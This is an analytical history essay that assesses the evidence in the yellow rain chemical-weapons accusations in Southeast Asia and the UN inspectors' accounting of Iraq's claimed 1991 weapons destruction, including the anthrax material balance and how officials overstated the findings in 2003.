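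People in Jiangsu also mistook bee droppings for poison from aircraft, even though there was no war there. Unlike in the Hmong case, scientists checked for illness and looked for a natural cause within about a year. The Hmong had been under real air attack, and the first officials to question them asked about chemical weapons.

Residents of the Indian city of Lucknow had the same fear in February 1991, during the Gulf War. *Yellow rain in Lucknow* (Gupta, Bhattacharya and Khandelwal, 1992) reports that they panicked for several days because they thought the yellow spots might have come from the fighting, and that some complained of itching where the material had touched their skin. The researchers found pollen, got no blue stain with the protein dye that Meselson's group had used, and identified the spots as bee droppings. The itching may have been an allergy to the pollen, but the episode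 shows how easily people can link a harmless shower to symptoms.

Meselson and his colleagues suspected that bee feces also explained an earlier accusation, this one against the United States. In 1964 Cambodia complained to the UN Security Council that American and South Vietnamese aircraft were spraying villages with a lethal yellow powder. The resemblance is striking, but they had no samples that could confirm their suspicion.

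### What the identification proved

The microscope work, the protein tests and the showers together establish that the yellow samples were bee feces. They do not prove that nobody ever used a chemical weapon in Laos or Cambodia. A minority of refugees had described red, green, white or black material, and the bee finding does not cover those reports. It also only partly covers the Cambodian leaf and stem that Haig's speech relied on. According to the Detroit handout, nobody had looked for pollen on them.

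The finding still badly damaged the accusation, because the US government had consistently described the weapon as a yellow, rain-like spray. In their 1986 letter, Seeley and his colleagues considered what else could have carried the toxins. Trichothecenes hardly evaporate, so the weapon could not have been a gas. A fine mist would drift instead of falling, and it would require dense clouds at ground level, which witnesses had not described. The remaining possibility was a coarse spray, which should have left a residue, but every known sample of such residue was bee feces. A believer in the attacks had to suppose that some other substance had killed thousands of people without anyone describing it or collecting any. Meselson put the chance that bees had happened to fly over during real attacks at next to nothing.

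In September 1985 William Kucewicz, a member of the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, raised a different objection. Meselson and Seeley had brought bee feces and food back from Thailand to test whether the toxins occurred there naturally. In *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, Kucewicz (1985) revealed that the tests had found no trichothecenes, and that the scientists had left this out of their recent long article on yellow rain in *Scientific American*. Meselson told him that they had to omit a lot of data because of the magazine's length limits.

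That October, Meselson (1985) gave a fuller answer in a letter to another critic, a geologist at the University of Colorado. He wrote that the unpublished results came from two samples of bee feces and 11 of food and other materials. He said the article had argued that the reports of toxins in yellow rain were unconfirmed and unconvincing, and had cited the Army's negative results on more than 80 samples from alleged attacks. He said it had never claimed that the toxins occurred naturally in bee feces.

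That is a fair defence of the article, but Kucewicz also had a point. In 1983 Ashton, Meselson and colleagues had suggested that mold growing on bee droppings might have produced the toxins. Readers who remembered this would have wanted to know that the first tests gave it no support, even though two samples were too few to rule it out. The negative results did not weaken the identification of the spots, which rested on the pollen, but they made it harder to explain the toxins that Mirocha and Rosen had reported in yellow powders. If bee droppings did not normally contain trichothecenes, either the powders had picked them up elsewhere or the two laboratories had made a mistake.

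## The toxin tests, the witnesses and the remaining dispute over yellow rain

Two American university laboratories, Chester Mirocha's at Minnesota and Joseph Rosen's at Rutgers, reported trichothecenes in yellow powders that turned out to be mostly bee droppings. Government laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Sweden then tested for the same toxins using essentially the same method, but could not confirm the findings.

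### How chemists look for traces of a toxin

The method combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. A chemist dissolves the toxins out of the sample and usually treats them so that they evaporate more easily. A stream of gas then carries the vapour through a long, thin, heated tube with a coated wall. Substances cling to the coating to different degrees, so they leave the tube at different times. A second instrument at the far end gives the molecules an electric charge, breaks many of them apart and sorts the pieces by mass. If something leaves the tube at the same moment as pure T-2 and breaks into the same pieces in the same proportions, the chemist identifies it as T-2. The chemist then works out the amount of T-2 from the strength of the signal.

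To detect very small amounts of a toxin, chemists often record only a few masses instead of the whole pattern. This makes the test more sensitive but discards information that could distinguish the toxin from a look-alike. Rosen's laboratory tested the ABC News powder this way. *Presence of four Fusarium mycotoxins and synthetic material in 'yellow rain'* (1982) reports at least 48 parts per million of T-2 and similar amounts of two other trichothecenes.

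Contamination is a serious risk at these levels. Ten parts per billion in a gram of blood is ten billionths of a gram of toxin. A chemist who has handled a milligram of pure T-2 has handled 100,000 times that amount, so an invisible residue on a flask could account for the whole reading. Chemists at the US Army laboratory and at Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. Mirocha's laboratory was an obvious choice because of its long experience with these toxins, but that experience also raised the risk of contamination. Meselson and Robinson count more than 20 papers that it had published in the previous four years on trichothecenes, including the same toxins it then reported in the Asian samples. The laboratory had passed the 1981 blind test, but contamination is sporadic, so one clean result does not rule it out in later runs.

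The UN's experts found out how unreliable such tests could be when they sent three laboratories samples from Laos, along with a clean blank and controls spiked with toxin. *The Environmental Samples From Southeast Asia That Have Been Analyzed for Trichothecenes* (Robinson and Meselson, 1983) reports that two of the laboratories found no trichothecenes even in the spiked controls. The third found or suspected four of them in everything it tested, including the blank. Without the blank and the spiked controls, the UN would have had two negative reports and one positive one, and could not have known that all three were unreliable.

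### Sample C-168-81

Sample C-168-81, a yellow powder from a rock in Laos, gave the highest toxin reading in the yellow rain affair. It reached Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack, and Mirocha reported 143 parts per million of T-2 and 27 of DAS. Mirocha, Pawlosky and colleagues (1983), including Sharon Watson, wrote that trichothecenes do not occur naturally on such materials and connected the toxins with the attacks on the Hmong.

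Porton Down and the US Army laboratory in Maryland each tested part of the same powder. Both should have been able to detect a few parts per million, but neither could confirm the T-2 or the DAS.

By 1992 the Army laboratory had reported testing 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, all of them negative. Porton found no trichothecenes in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood, urine or tissue. The Swedish defence laboratory found none in about 50 samples, and the French found none in the samples they tested. Britain did not publish its results until 1986. Until then, according to Robinson and colleagues, internal US documents and press reports included claims that Britain was holding back confirmation to avoid upsetting Moscow.

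*Yellow Rain Analysis Eval*, a document on the CIA's website, reports that the Army laboratory may have detected two trichothecenes in picogram amounts (trillionths of a gram). Outside laboratories could not check this because their methods were less sensitive. The document still concludes that there was no evidence of a chemical warfare agent.

### Whether the toxins had decayed

Army medical intelligence replied, reasonably, that the toxins had broken down before the government laboratories tested for them. Supporters of the accusation told Tucker that most of the samples were never sent to Minnesota or Rutgers, and had sat on a shelf for months while government chemists worked out how to test them. P. J. Hannan of the US Naval Research Laboratory also found that trichothecenes react with plant material and disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week.

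Hannan's finding could explain many negative results from leaves, but it makes the original positive result harder to explain. The Cambodian leaf and stem that Haig's speech relied on reached Mirocha about four months after the alleged attack, and he still found 109 parts per million of nivalenol. If an aircraft or shell had put the toxin there, something such as cold storage must have stopped it from disappearing. Alternatively, mold growing on the leaf could have kept producing it.

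Decay is an even weaker explanation for C-168-81, which came from a rock. Its toxins would have had to survive for seven months before Mirocha's test and then almost vanish before the Army's, about a year later. Pure T-2 and DAS are stable, and Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment in which the toxins broke down under the two government laboratories' storage conditions. Contamination in Minnesota seems more likely.

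Toxins disappear quickly from the body, which casts doubt on the positive blood tests. In a 1988 report, Army scientists described injecting monkeys with T-2 and tracking HT-2, which the body makes from it. They concluded that HT-2 in the blood would reveal poisoning only within the first six hours. Most alleged victims from Laos gave blood weeks after the attack they described, because they first had to walk to Thailand. Any toxin in their blood probably came from a more recent source, such as food, or from contamination in the laboratory.

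### Positive results from people who had not been attacked

The State Department said that the Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes only in samples from alleged attacks and never in controls. Meselson and Robinson cite an internal report from April 1987 that contradicts this. A member of the Army's medical intelligence centre had reviewed the Minnesota results for 146 people the Army had classified as controls and found that 24 had tested positive for T-2 or HT-2. He concluded that the blood and urine tests could not be used as evidence of toxin warfare. The centre may never have told Mirocha that some of his positive samples came from controls.

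These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a positive test provided. Mirocha and his colleagues had reported toxins in nearly 40 percent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. Among the controls, the rate was 24 out of 146, or 16.4 percent.

likelihood ratio ≈ 40 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.4

If someone had a 50 percent chance of having been exposed before the test result was known, a positive result would raise it to about 71 percent, which is weak evidence for accusing a government of breaking two treaties. A positive result would have been much stronger evidence if the controls had all tested negative, as officials said they had.

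Even 2.4 is probably too generous, because it compares samples with people and covers different years. The 1987 report also counted the alleged victims person by person:

| Comparison | Alleged victims testing positive | Controls testing positive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 paper against the 1987 controls | nearly 40% of about 80 samples | 24 of 146 people (16%) | 2.4 |
| 1987 report, all years | 40 of 142 people (28%) | 24 of 146 people (16%) | 1.7 |
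| 1987 report, 1984–85 only | 7 of 38 people (18%) | 20 of 125 people (16%) | 1.2 |

Most of the controls gave samples in 1984 or 1985, but more than half of the alleged victims who tested positive gave theirs in 1982. In the years with many controls, the two groups' results hardly differed.

The refugees and the controls were still not a perfect match. Refugees who had just come out of Laos may have eaten moldier food than the controls, which would raise their rate even without an attack. But the refugees gave blood so late that a low rate does not prove they were never exposed.

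The 1987 report also shows that the laboratory tested second portions of some positive samples, and none came back positive. The report still accepts Mirocha's work, citing his reputation and his results on quality-control tests. But a positive result that disappears on a repeat test suggests either stray contamination or a signal too faint for the method to measure reliably.

Canadian investigators separately tested 270 people in Thailand who had not reported an attack, and found trichothecenes in the blood of five. (Tucker cites a Canadian report from 1982, while Robinson and colleagues date the sampling to 1984.) Watson objected that the blood came from soldiers in Bangkok who ate refrigerated food, on which mold can produce T-2, so they were poor controls for villagers without electricity. She may have been right, but the result showed that people in the region could have these toxins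 in their blood without an attack. The Canadian rate was about 2 percent, far below the 16 percent among Minnesota's controls, which suggests that diet does not explain all the positive results and gives another reason to suspect contamination in the Minnesota tests.

Scientists still disagreed about how common the toxins were in nature. Watson said only one of 13 strains of the relevant mold from Thailand had produced trichothecenes in the laboratory. In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Meselson's group cited a Canadian study in which one of four strains from a Thai leaf had produced them at 1,000 parts per million. Porton scientists found the toxins in Thai food crops in 1987. Haig was therefore wrong to call them "not indigenous to the region", but the evidence that T-2 occurs naturally at the level reported in C-168-81 is poor.

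The best medical evidence for the accusation was probably the autopsy of a Khmer Rouge soldier who had died after an alleged attack in February 1982. Both Mirocha and Rosen found trichothecenes in his organs, which makes a laboratory mistake less likely. The highest levels were in his stomach and gut, as would be expected if he had eaten moldy food. Defenders of the accusation answered that he could have inhaled coarse droplets, coughed them up and swallowed them. Nobody can test the tissue again, because the samples from the US investigation no longer exist.

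### Rechecking the witnesses

The joint State and Defense Department team that went to Thailand in November 1983 was the first to check systematically what refugees had told earlier interviewers. It interviewed the same people again and compared their accounts with those of others who had been at the same place at the same time.

Many accounts changed. One Hmong man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes" and watched six people die. The team asked how he knew so much about the village when he had been fighting in a distant part of the jungle, and he said others had told him. A woman whom a British nurse had recorded as a victim now said that planes had flown over her village but that she had never experienced a chemical attack. Another man described gassings when other Hmong were present but denied them when an interviewer spoke to him alone.

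The team also cross-checked accounts and found that three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, or on where some yellow rain had fallen. The team explained that the Hmong dated events by season, so the exact dates in earlier interviews had probably come from the questioners. That weakens the US claim that secret intelligence had confirmed the time and place of every attack. A former resistance commander who had spent eight years on Phu Bia, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, said he had never seen any sign of one.

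The team telegraphed Washington that refugees were generally not "accurate reporters of reality". That was a harsh description of people who had lost their homes and relatives. The interviews suggest more specific problems, such as hearsay, pressure from other refugees, and questions that assumed an attack.

According to Meselson and Robinson, the team also investigated new reports of 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Doctors attributed the symptoms to smoke, explosions, heat or battle fatigue. Meselson and Robinson's earlier article with Jeanne Guillemin mentioned only "at least a dozen" suspected attacks up to May 1984 and dated the team's departure to October 1985 rather than October 1986. The later account is probably more reliable. In both accounts, the team reported in November 1985 that the information about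 yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government never announced this finding.

Guillemin reviewed the records of 217 interviews from 1979 to 1983, 193 of them with Hmong refugees. Only five people described the full set of symptoms in the Haig report. Eight percent mentioned bloody vomiting, 10 percent bloody diarrhoea, and 21 percent rashes or blisters. People who received different doses would not all have the same symptoms, but an analyst who read these interviews without already suspecting a toxin would have had little reason to think of one.

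Army medical intelligence replied that the attacks had mostly stopped by the time the team arrived. That could explain why the team found no fresh cases, but not why people withdrew their accounts of earlier ones.

### Soldiers, a pilot and the missing shells

If the attacks had happened, hundreds of soldiers would have taken part in or seen them. Merle Pribbenow, a CIA officer in Southeast Asia from 1981 to 1983, later wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, some of whom had fought in battles where chemical weapons had supposedly been used. None knew of Vietnam having or using them. Pribbenow said CIA analysts and senior policymakers "did not like the answer". According to Tucker, other defectors did describe Soviet advisers training Vietnamese troops to use chemical shells. But Pribbenow's group was looking for evidence of use and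 found none among the soldiers most likely to have seen it.

The Lao pilot remained the most important witness from the attacking side. *Ignorance as Bias* (Hillmer and Yang, 2017) quotes from a report of his original account, in which he described two types of rocket, one of which he was to fire only at targets away from Lao and Vietnamese troops, to protect them from "poison smoke". This is more specific than most refugee testimony and deserves some weight. The paper does not mention the Air Force major's doubts after the second interrogation.

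Nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical rocket or shell, although witnesses mentioned rockets in more than half of the 60 interviews summarised in the Haig report, and refugees handed in many samples of yellow spots. Meselson and Robinson estimated that many of the alleged attacks would have required tons of toxin, and rockets carrying that much would have left a lot of debris. T-2 is about as deadly to inhale as phosgene, a gas from the First World War. Military tables for phosgene listed 7 to 70 grams per square metre as the amount needed to cause casualties among 30 percent of the people in an area, which is 70 to 700 kilograms for a village covering one hectare.

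### The case that some attacks were real

A few researchers still think that chemical attacks took place, even if the weapon was not a trichothecene. The fullest version of this argument is *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), in which Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer analysed 8,529 pages of newly declassified US documents. Katz, a public health researcher, was also a consultant to the State Department, and Singer had supervised her doctoral thesis on the subject.

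They collected details of 766 alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia, Afghanistan and Thailand. They found that refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. Symptoms were similar in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and looked to them like mass poisoning rather than any local disease. They pointed out that bee droppings could not have made anyone ill, that some samples with T-2 contained no pollen, and that nobody knew of such bee flights in Afghanistan.

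Katz and Singer divided the evidence into 12 blocks. They rated how trustworthy each block was and how strongly it supported each of three explanations, then combined the ratings into a score of up to 10. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.6, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3.0. They concluded that attacks with lethal chemicals or toxins had occurred, but they could not identify the agent, the motive or who was ultimately responsible. They acknowledged that their own bias could affect the ratings, and published the documents so that others could check them.

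Katz and Singer's openness is admirable, but their scoring has serious problems. They rate how well evidence fits an explanation without properly considering how likely the same evidence would be if that explanation were false. The block of attack reports, for example, gets a "strong" rating for deliberate attacks and none for the alternatives, although sincere rumours in a war zone would also produce detailed reports. Several blocks depend on the same refugees, so their testimony counts more than once. The averages leave out the blocks on sampling methods and the conduct of the investigation, where the worst weaknesses lie. The critics argue that bees made the spots, war and disease made people ill, and rumour connected the two. Katz and Singer score natural causes and fabrication separately, so this combined explanation never gets a score.

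The 60 percent agreement with intelligence has the same weakness as the matches in the 1982 intelligence estimate. In a war zone, many reports would coincide with real flights and battles anyway.

Katz and Singer also wrote that all the US control samples had tested negative, but the 1987 report had 24 positive controls. The criteria they describe may explain the discrepancy. A positive blood test counted only if a urine test or a highly credible intelligence report of an attack supported it. Controls could not have an attack report, so the rule made it easier for an alleged victim than for a control to count as positive.

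Katz and Singer consider interviews from before 1983 more reliable than later ones, because by 1983 refugees had learned that being a victim had advantages. This is a good reason to distrust new claims made after 1983, but not retractions, since anyone hoping to benefit would have stuck to the original account.

Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian veterinary pathologist and expert on mold toxins, put more weight on the number of reports. He accepted that some were exaggerated or invented, but thought it highly unlikely that the essentials of all of them were. No known disease in the region could have sickened people, animals and plants together. But such reports could also arise without a single cause. A villager who believed that poison had fallen might blame it for a sick child, some dead chickens and a failed crop that had nothing to do with one another.

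Hillmer and Yang, a historian and a biologist, say they are agnostic and want more research. Their commentary criticises a 2012 episode of the American radio show *Radiolab*, whose hosts pressed a Hmong survivor, Eng Yang, to accept the bee explanation. They are right that the show should have mentioned Katz and Singer's work. Mirocha told them that he could not run a controlled experiment but was confident he had found what he reported. He also noted that Meselson had once accepted a natural explanation for a Soviet anthrax outbreak that in fact came from a weapons plant. That is a fair reason to check Meselson's work carefully. But Hillmer and Yang also write that nobody had tested the bee explanation by looking for toxins in the samples. This overlooks the hundreds of negative results from government laboratories.

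The most plausible remaining possibility is that some victims were exposed to a riot-control agent or a similar incapacitating chemical, rather than a toxin weapon. Meselson and Robinson accept that forces in the region used riot-control agents. Tucker adds that a declassified 1969 US military memorandum lists four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces seemed to have used an unknown incapacitating chemical. He suggests that heavy exposure to something similar might have killed small children and old people in Laos. This would fit the reports of coloured smoke and coughing better than trichothecenes do, but it remains a guess because nobody has identified such an agent in a sample or a victim from Laos or Cambodia.

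Afghanistan is a separate question because the evidence about bees does not apply there. The main physical evidence was T-2 on the outside of a Soviet gas mask obtained in Kabul. A Dutch journalist also filmed a Soviet helicopter dropping canisters that gave off a yellow cloud, and reportedly developed blisters after entering the village. The State and Defense Department team spent two weeks in Pakistan in 1985 and could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion.

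### The official US position

The Reagan administration repeated the accusation in its reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, including the one for 1987. It never published the field team's negative findings. In 1991, at his confirmation hearings as CIA director, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false", but did not elaborate.

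In 1994 three scientists at an Army research centre openly criticised the investigation, calling it "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation" of alleged chemical warfare. Intelligence analysts who had worked on the case, including Watson and Gary Crocker, told Tucker between 1996 and 2000 that they stood by their conclusions about Laos and Cambodia.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of a Soviet biological weapons organisation who defected in 1992, doubted the charge. He said he could not imagine the Soviet Union making large amounts of mold toxins without his knowing. But he was not familiar with the separate chemical weapons programme, so he could not rule out the charge.

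Tucker reported in 2001 that the United States had apparently dropped its claim about Afghanistan but had not retracted the one about Southeast Asia. Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2008 that the United States had still not withdrawn the charges, and it seems to have made no public retraction since.

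## Iraq's claim to have destroyed its weapons, and the inspections of 2002–2003

Investigators of yellow rain had leaves, powders and blood to test, but inspectors in Iraq had to decide whether the country still had weapons that its government said it had blown up, melted down or poured into the ground years earlier.

### The secret destruction of 1991

After the Gulf War Iraq declared some of its banned weapons and hid the rest. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear weapons, and those from UNSCOM covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles until UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999. In June 1991 Iraq blocked inspectors at two sites, and the heads of the IAEA and UNSCOM went to Baghdad to secure Iraq's promise to comply.

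According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq later said that Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal had ordered the destruction of the hidden weapons in early July. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and ran the country's military industries. By this account, Iraqi personnel spent that summer destroying missiles, launchers, bombs and warheads filled with chemical and biological agents, and stocks of those agents. Iraq said it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

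Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had kept back some weapons and then destroyed them. An UNSCOM document on the website of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) lists 48 operational missiles that Iraq had declared and 85 that it had kept back, along with 30 chemical or biological missile warheads that it had declared and 45 that it had kept back. Iraq had declared no biological weapons.

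Iraq had broken resolution 687 twice, first by hiding the weapons and then by destroying them without inspectors present. It had also ruined the evidence that could have shown they were gone, because its personnel had blown up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert, and melted down other items. In 1997 Iraq told the Security Council that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded" because it had not foreseen having to prove it. That explanation is hard to believe, since Iraq had accepted a resolution requiring supervised destruction shortly before it destroyed the weapons. UNSCOM thought Iraq had meant to hide that the weapons had ever existed, in which case it would not have wanted records.

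Iraq then lied about the destruction. It said it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM marked the spots with crosses, compared them with aerial photographs from that month, and saw that nothing had happened there. Iraq changed the date to October, but it had coached its witnesses to support the false story until August 1997. It also moved wreckage between destruction sites. But the launchers were gone, and UNSCOM eventually accounted for all of them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. An inspector who had caught Iraq lying about the date had good reason to doubt the rest of the story, even though the main claim was true.

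The biological programme did even more damage to Iraq's credibility. Until July 1995 Iraq denied ever having one. Bombing had missed the programme's main factory, Al Hakam, and Iraq disguised it as a maker of animal feed and pesticide. The bacteria in the "pesticide" could not kill insects. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a weapons programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of weapons documents from his chicken farm, and disclosed much more, including bombs and warheads filled with anthrax and other agents. UNSCOM was still trying to check these declarations when inspections ended in December 1998.

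### The inspections resume

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last opportunity to disarm peacefully. It required a full declaration and "immediate, unconditional and active" cooperation. Inspectors returned on 27 November after almost four years away.

On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the part on biological weapons was essentially a reorganised version of Iraq's 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts relied heavily on declarations from 1996. The declaration contained new material on recent missile projects and civilian biology, but little on what had happened to the old weapons. A government that had destroyed its weapons and its records would also have had little to add, so this did not show that Iraq was hiding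 anything.

Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January about a more suspicious omission. Iraq had resubmitted a 1999 document without a table showing the import of about 650 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. That was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Someone had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate. Iraq's foreign minister replied that Iraq had declared all its imports, but Blix said, "This is not evidence." In February Iraq acknowledged the import and said it had counted the material as part of what it had lost.

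Blix distinguished between cooperation on process, which mostly meant giving inspectors access to sites, and cooperation on substance, which meant explaining what had happened to the weapons. He thought Iraq was cooperating fairly well on process but not on substance, and said it had still not genuinely accepted disarmament. US officials used the report to support their case, as RFE/RL (2003) noted the next day.

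By the end of February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice. It had taken over 300 chemical and biological samples, and the three-quarters it had screened were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Inspectors used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground factories and found none. Intelligence agencies had directed them to some of the sites, so the failure to find weapons was evidence in Iraq's favour. But it was not conclusive, because inspectors could easily have missed a few trucks or a hidden store in a country that size.

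The inspectors did find some violations. They and the Iraqis found 18 empty chemical rocket warheads, which Iraq said it had overlooked. Blix said this could be true, but that the first ones found might also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Iraq had also declared a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, which had flown 183 kilometres in a test, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and Iraq had destroyed 34 by 7 March.

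### The 29 clusters

UNMOVIC's most detailed statement of what was still in doubt was a 173-page working document dated 6 March 2003. UNMOVIC staff had sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 "clusters": 5 on missiles, 6 on munitions, 7 on chemical weapons and 11 on biological weapons. Each cluster ended with a list of actions Iraq could take to help resolve it. The lists were partly meant to protect Iraq from demands for new kinds of evidence once it had supplied what UNMOVIC had asked for.

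Iraq could have followed some of this advice quickly. UNMOVIC wanted the name and whereabouts of the officer who had compiled the air force document that led to the figure of 6,500 missing chemical bombs. It also suggested that Iraq insist that its scientists give private interviews. Other requests were harder to meet. For example, UNMOVIC wanted evidence of what had happened to a credit of 738,145 dinars, about $2.2 million, that Iraq's chemical weapons plant had held with foreign suppliers at the end of 1988.

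In many of the lists, UNMOVIC first asked Iraq to present any weapons it still had, and then to provide documents. If Iraq had no weapons and had destroyed the documents, it could do neither. UNMOVIC took this problem into account, and in some cases it accepted physical evidence or testimony instead. But it acknowledged that it was often hard to define every way an issue might be resolved.

The inspectors also recognised that some missing items no longer mattered. Any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would have lost most of its strength, and 39 tonnes of an ingredient for nerve agents had probably become unusable. Trichothecenes, the poisons at the centre of the yellow rain charge, were on the list too, but UNMOVIC thought Iraq had made too little to matter militarily. Anthrax was more worrying because its spores can survive for many years.

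### The anthrax balance

The material balance for anthrax starts with the amount Iraq made, which it declared as 8,445 litres. An annual report from Al Hakam supported the figure of 8,425 litres for 1990, and both inspection bodies considered the report credible. The remaining question was whether Iraq had made more than it declared.

One way to check Iraq's account was to track the ingredients. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, including yeast extract, which was important for growing anthrax. According to the Australian summary of UNSCOM's figures, Iraq imported 7,070 kilograms of yeast extract. Iraq said it had used 1,964 kilograms to grow three biological agents and lost 15. That should have left 5,091 kilograms, but UNSCOM destroyed only 4,942, so another 149 were missing.

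UNMOVIC calculated that 140 kilograms of yeast extract would have been enough to make 7,000 litres of anthrax. That is only 2 percent of the yeast extract Iraq had imported, so a small error in old records could look the same as a large secret stock of anthrax. UNMOVIC judged the 140 kilograms to be within the margin of uncertainty and advised against pursuing the yeast extract further, because more questions were unlikely to make the figures more precise.

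Estimates of how much anthrax Iraq could have made therefore varied widely. UNSCOM had estimated Iraq's potential, rather than actual, production at 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on the missing growth media, and at 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the equipment available.

UNMOVIC settled on an estimate of 7,000 extra litres of anthrax, which it thought Iraq had probably made in the first two weeks of January 1991, just before the Gulf War. Iraq said it had made no anthrax that year. But UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine factory where Iraq denied making any, and an Iraqi scientist said the factory's fermenters had been running that January. UNMOVIC also had unpublished information that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared. This was stronger evidence of undeclared production than the fermenters' capacity and the missing yeast extract,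 which showed only that production on this scale was possible.

With UNMOVIC's estimate of the extra production, the balance looks like this:

| Item | Litres of anthrax | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Declared production | 8,445 | Iraq, largely supported by the 1990 factory report |
| Possible undeclared production | + 7,000 | UNMOVIC's estimate |
| Put into bombs and warheads | − 4,975 | Iraq's declaration |
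| Lost during production and handling | − 53 | Iraq's declaration |
| Left in bulk in 1991 | about 10,400 | Calculated from the rows above |
| Bulk anthrax shown to be destroyed | no verified amount | UNSCOM found live anthrax at the dump but could not tell how much Iraq had poured there |
| Unaccounted for | about 10,400 | UNMOVIC gave about 10,000 |

Without the extra 7,000 litres, about 3,400 litres would have remained in bulk, almost exactly the amount Iraq said it had destroyed at Al Hakam. Inspectors still could not have subtracted that amount, because nobody had measured it.

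UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. Iraq was very unlikely to have brought it back in July 1991, when it was cleaning the factory and expecting inspectors. UNMOVIC therefore thought it highly probable that the destruction Iraq described had not happened, and concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

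The first part of this argument is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Iraq might have destroyed the anthrax at another place or time and lied about it, as it had lied about when it destroyed the launchers. UNMOVIC allowed for this possibility when it asked Iraq to prove any later destruction, but not when it stated its "strong presumption".

### From "unaccounted for" to "possessed"

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the American case to the Security Council. During his *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*, he held up a small vial to show how little dry anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001. He said that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that UNSCOM estimated it "could have produced 25,000 liters", and that Saddam Hussein had not "verifiably accounted for even one teaspoonful". He added that the Iraqis had never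 accounted for all the biological weapons they had admitted having, and said, "This is evidence, not conjecture" (quoted in UN News, 2024).

Powell's wording was mostly accurate, but he gave only the top of UNSCOM's range based on growth media, 25,000 litres, and left out the bottom, 15,000. His remark about the teaspoon was true only in the sense that nobody had verified the amounts destroyed. Iraq had kept no records of the destruction, so there would have been a gap in the accounting even if it had poured every litre into the ground. Although the gap was good evidence that Iraq had failed to prove its case, its likelihood ratio was not far above 1, which made it poor evidence that Iraq had weapons.

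The qualifications soon disappeared. *Powell at U.N*, a US military news report published by DVIDS, said UN inspectors had estimated that Iraq "had produced much more" than it declared, whereas Powell had said "could have". On 7 February an editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, counted Iraq among the regimes that "seek and possess" weapons of mass destruction. On 18 March Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam Hussein had decided on his own to destroy the weapons.

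Blix had said in January that there were strong indications Iraq had kept some anthrax after the date it claimed to have destroyed it, and that this anthrax "might still exist". So the inspectors also suspected Iraq, but the American and British governments presented the suspicion as a certainty.

They also had other evidence. Powell cited four Iraqi defectors who described biological weapons factories hidden in trucks, 18 of them according to PBS (2003). Several governments had given UNMOVIC similar reports, but its staff could not question the informants. When inspectors followed up these reports, they found mobile food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the movement of munitions in two of Powell's satellite images, taken several weeks apart, could just as easily have been routine.

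Iraq responded to Powell's speech with a long written rebuttal. In his covering remarks, Aldouri (2003), Iraq's ambassador to the UN, complained that Powell had 90 minutes to present his case and Iraq only seven to answer. He called the speech a collection of "fabrications" and "blatant lies". Like the Soviet denials over yellow rain, Iraq's response did little to change the odds that it was telling the truth.

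### Iraq's late attempts at proof

In February Iraq began to offer evidence that would have been harder to fake than a denial. It gave UNMOVIC a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and later sent lists for biological weapons and missiles. If inspectors could question these people separately, they could compare what each remembered about places, dates and amounts. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had coached witnesses before, so agreement would have been good evidence only on details that Iraq had not rehearsed with the people on the lists.

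Private interviews were hard to arrange. Blix said in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for one and only 10 had accepted its terms, 7 of them in the previous week. He planned to request interviews outside Iraq, where officials could not influence the witnesses. He also argued that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part in the destruction, it must have records of what they had destroyed. That was worth asking about, but people can often remember who they worked with without having a list of what they did.

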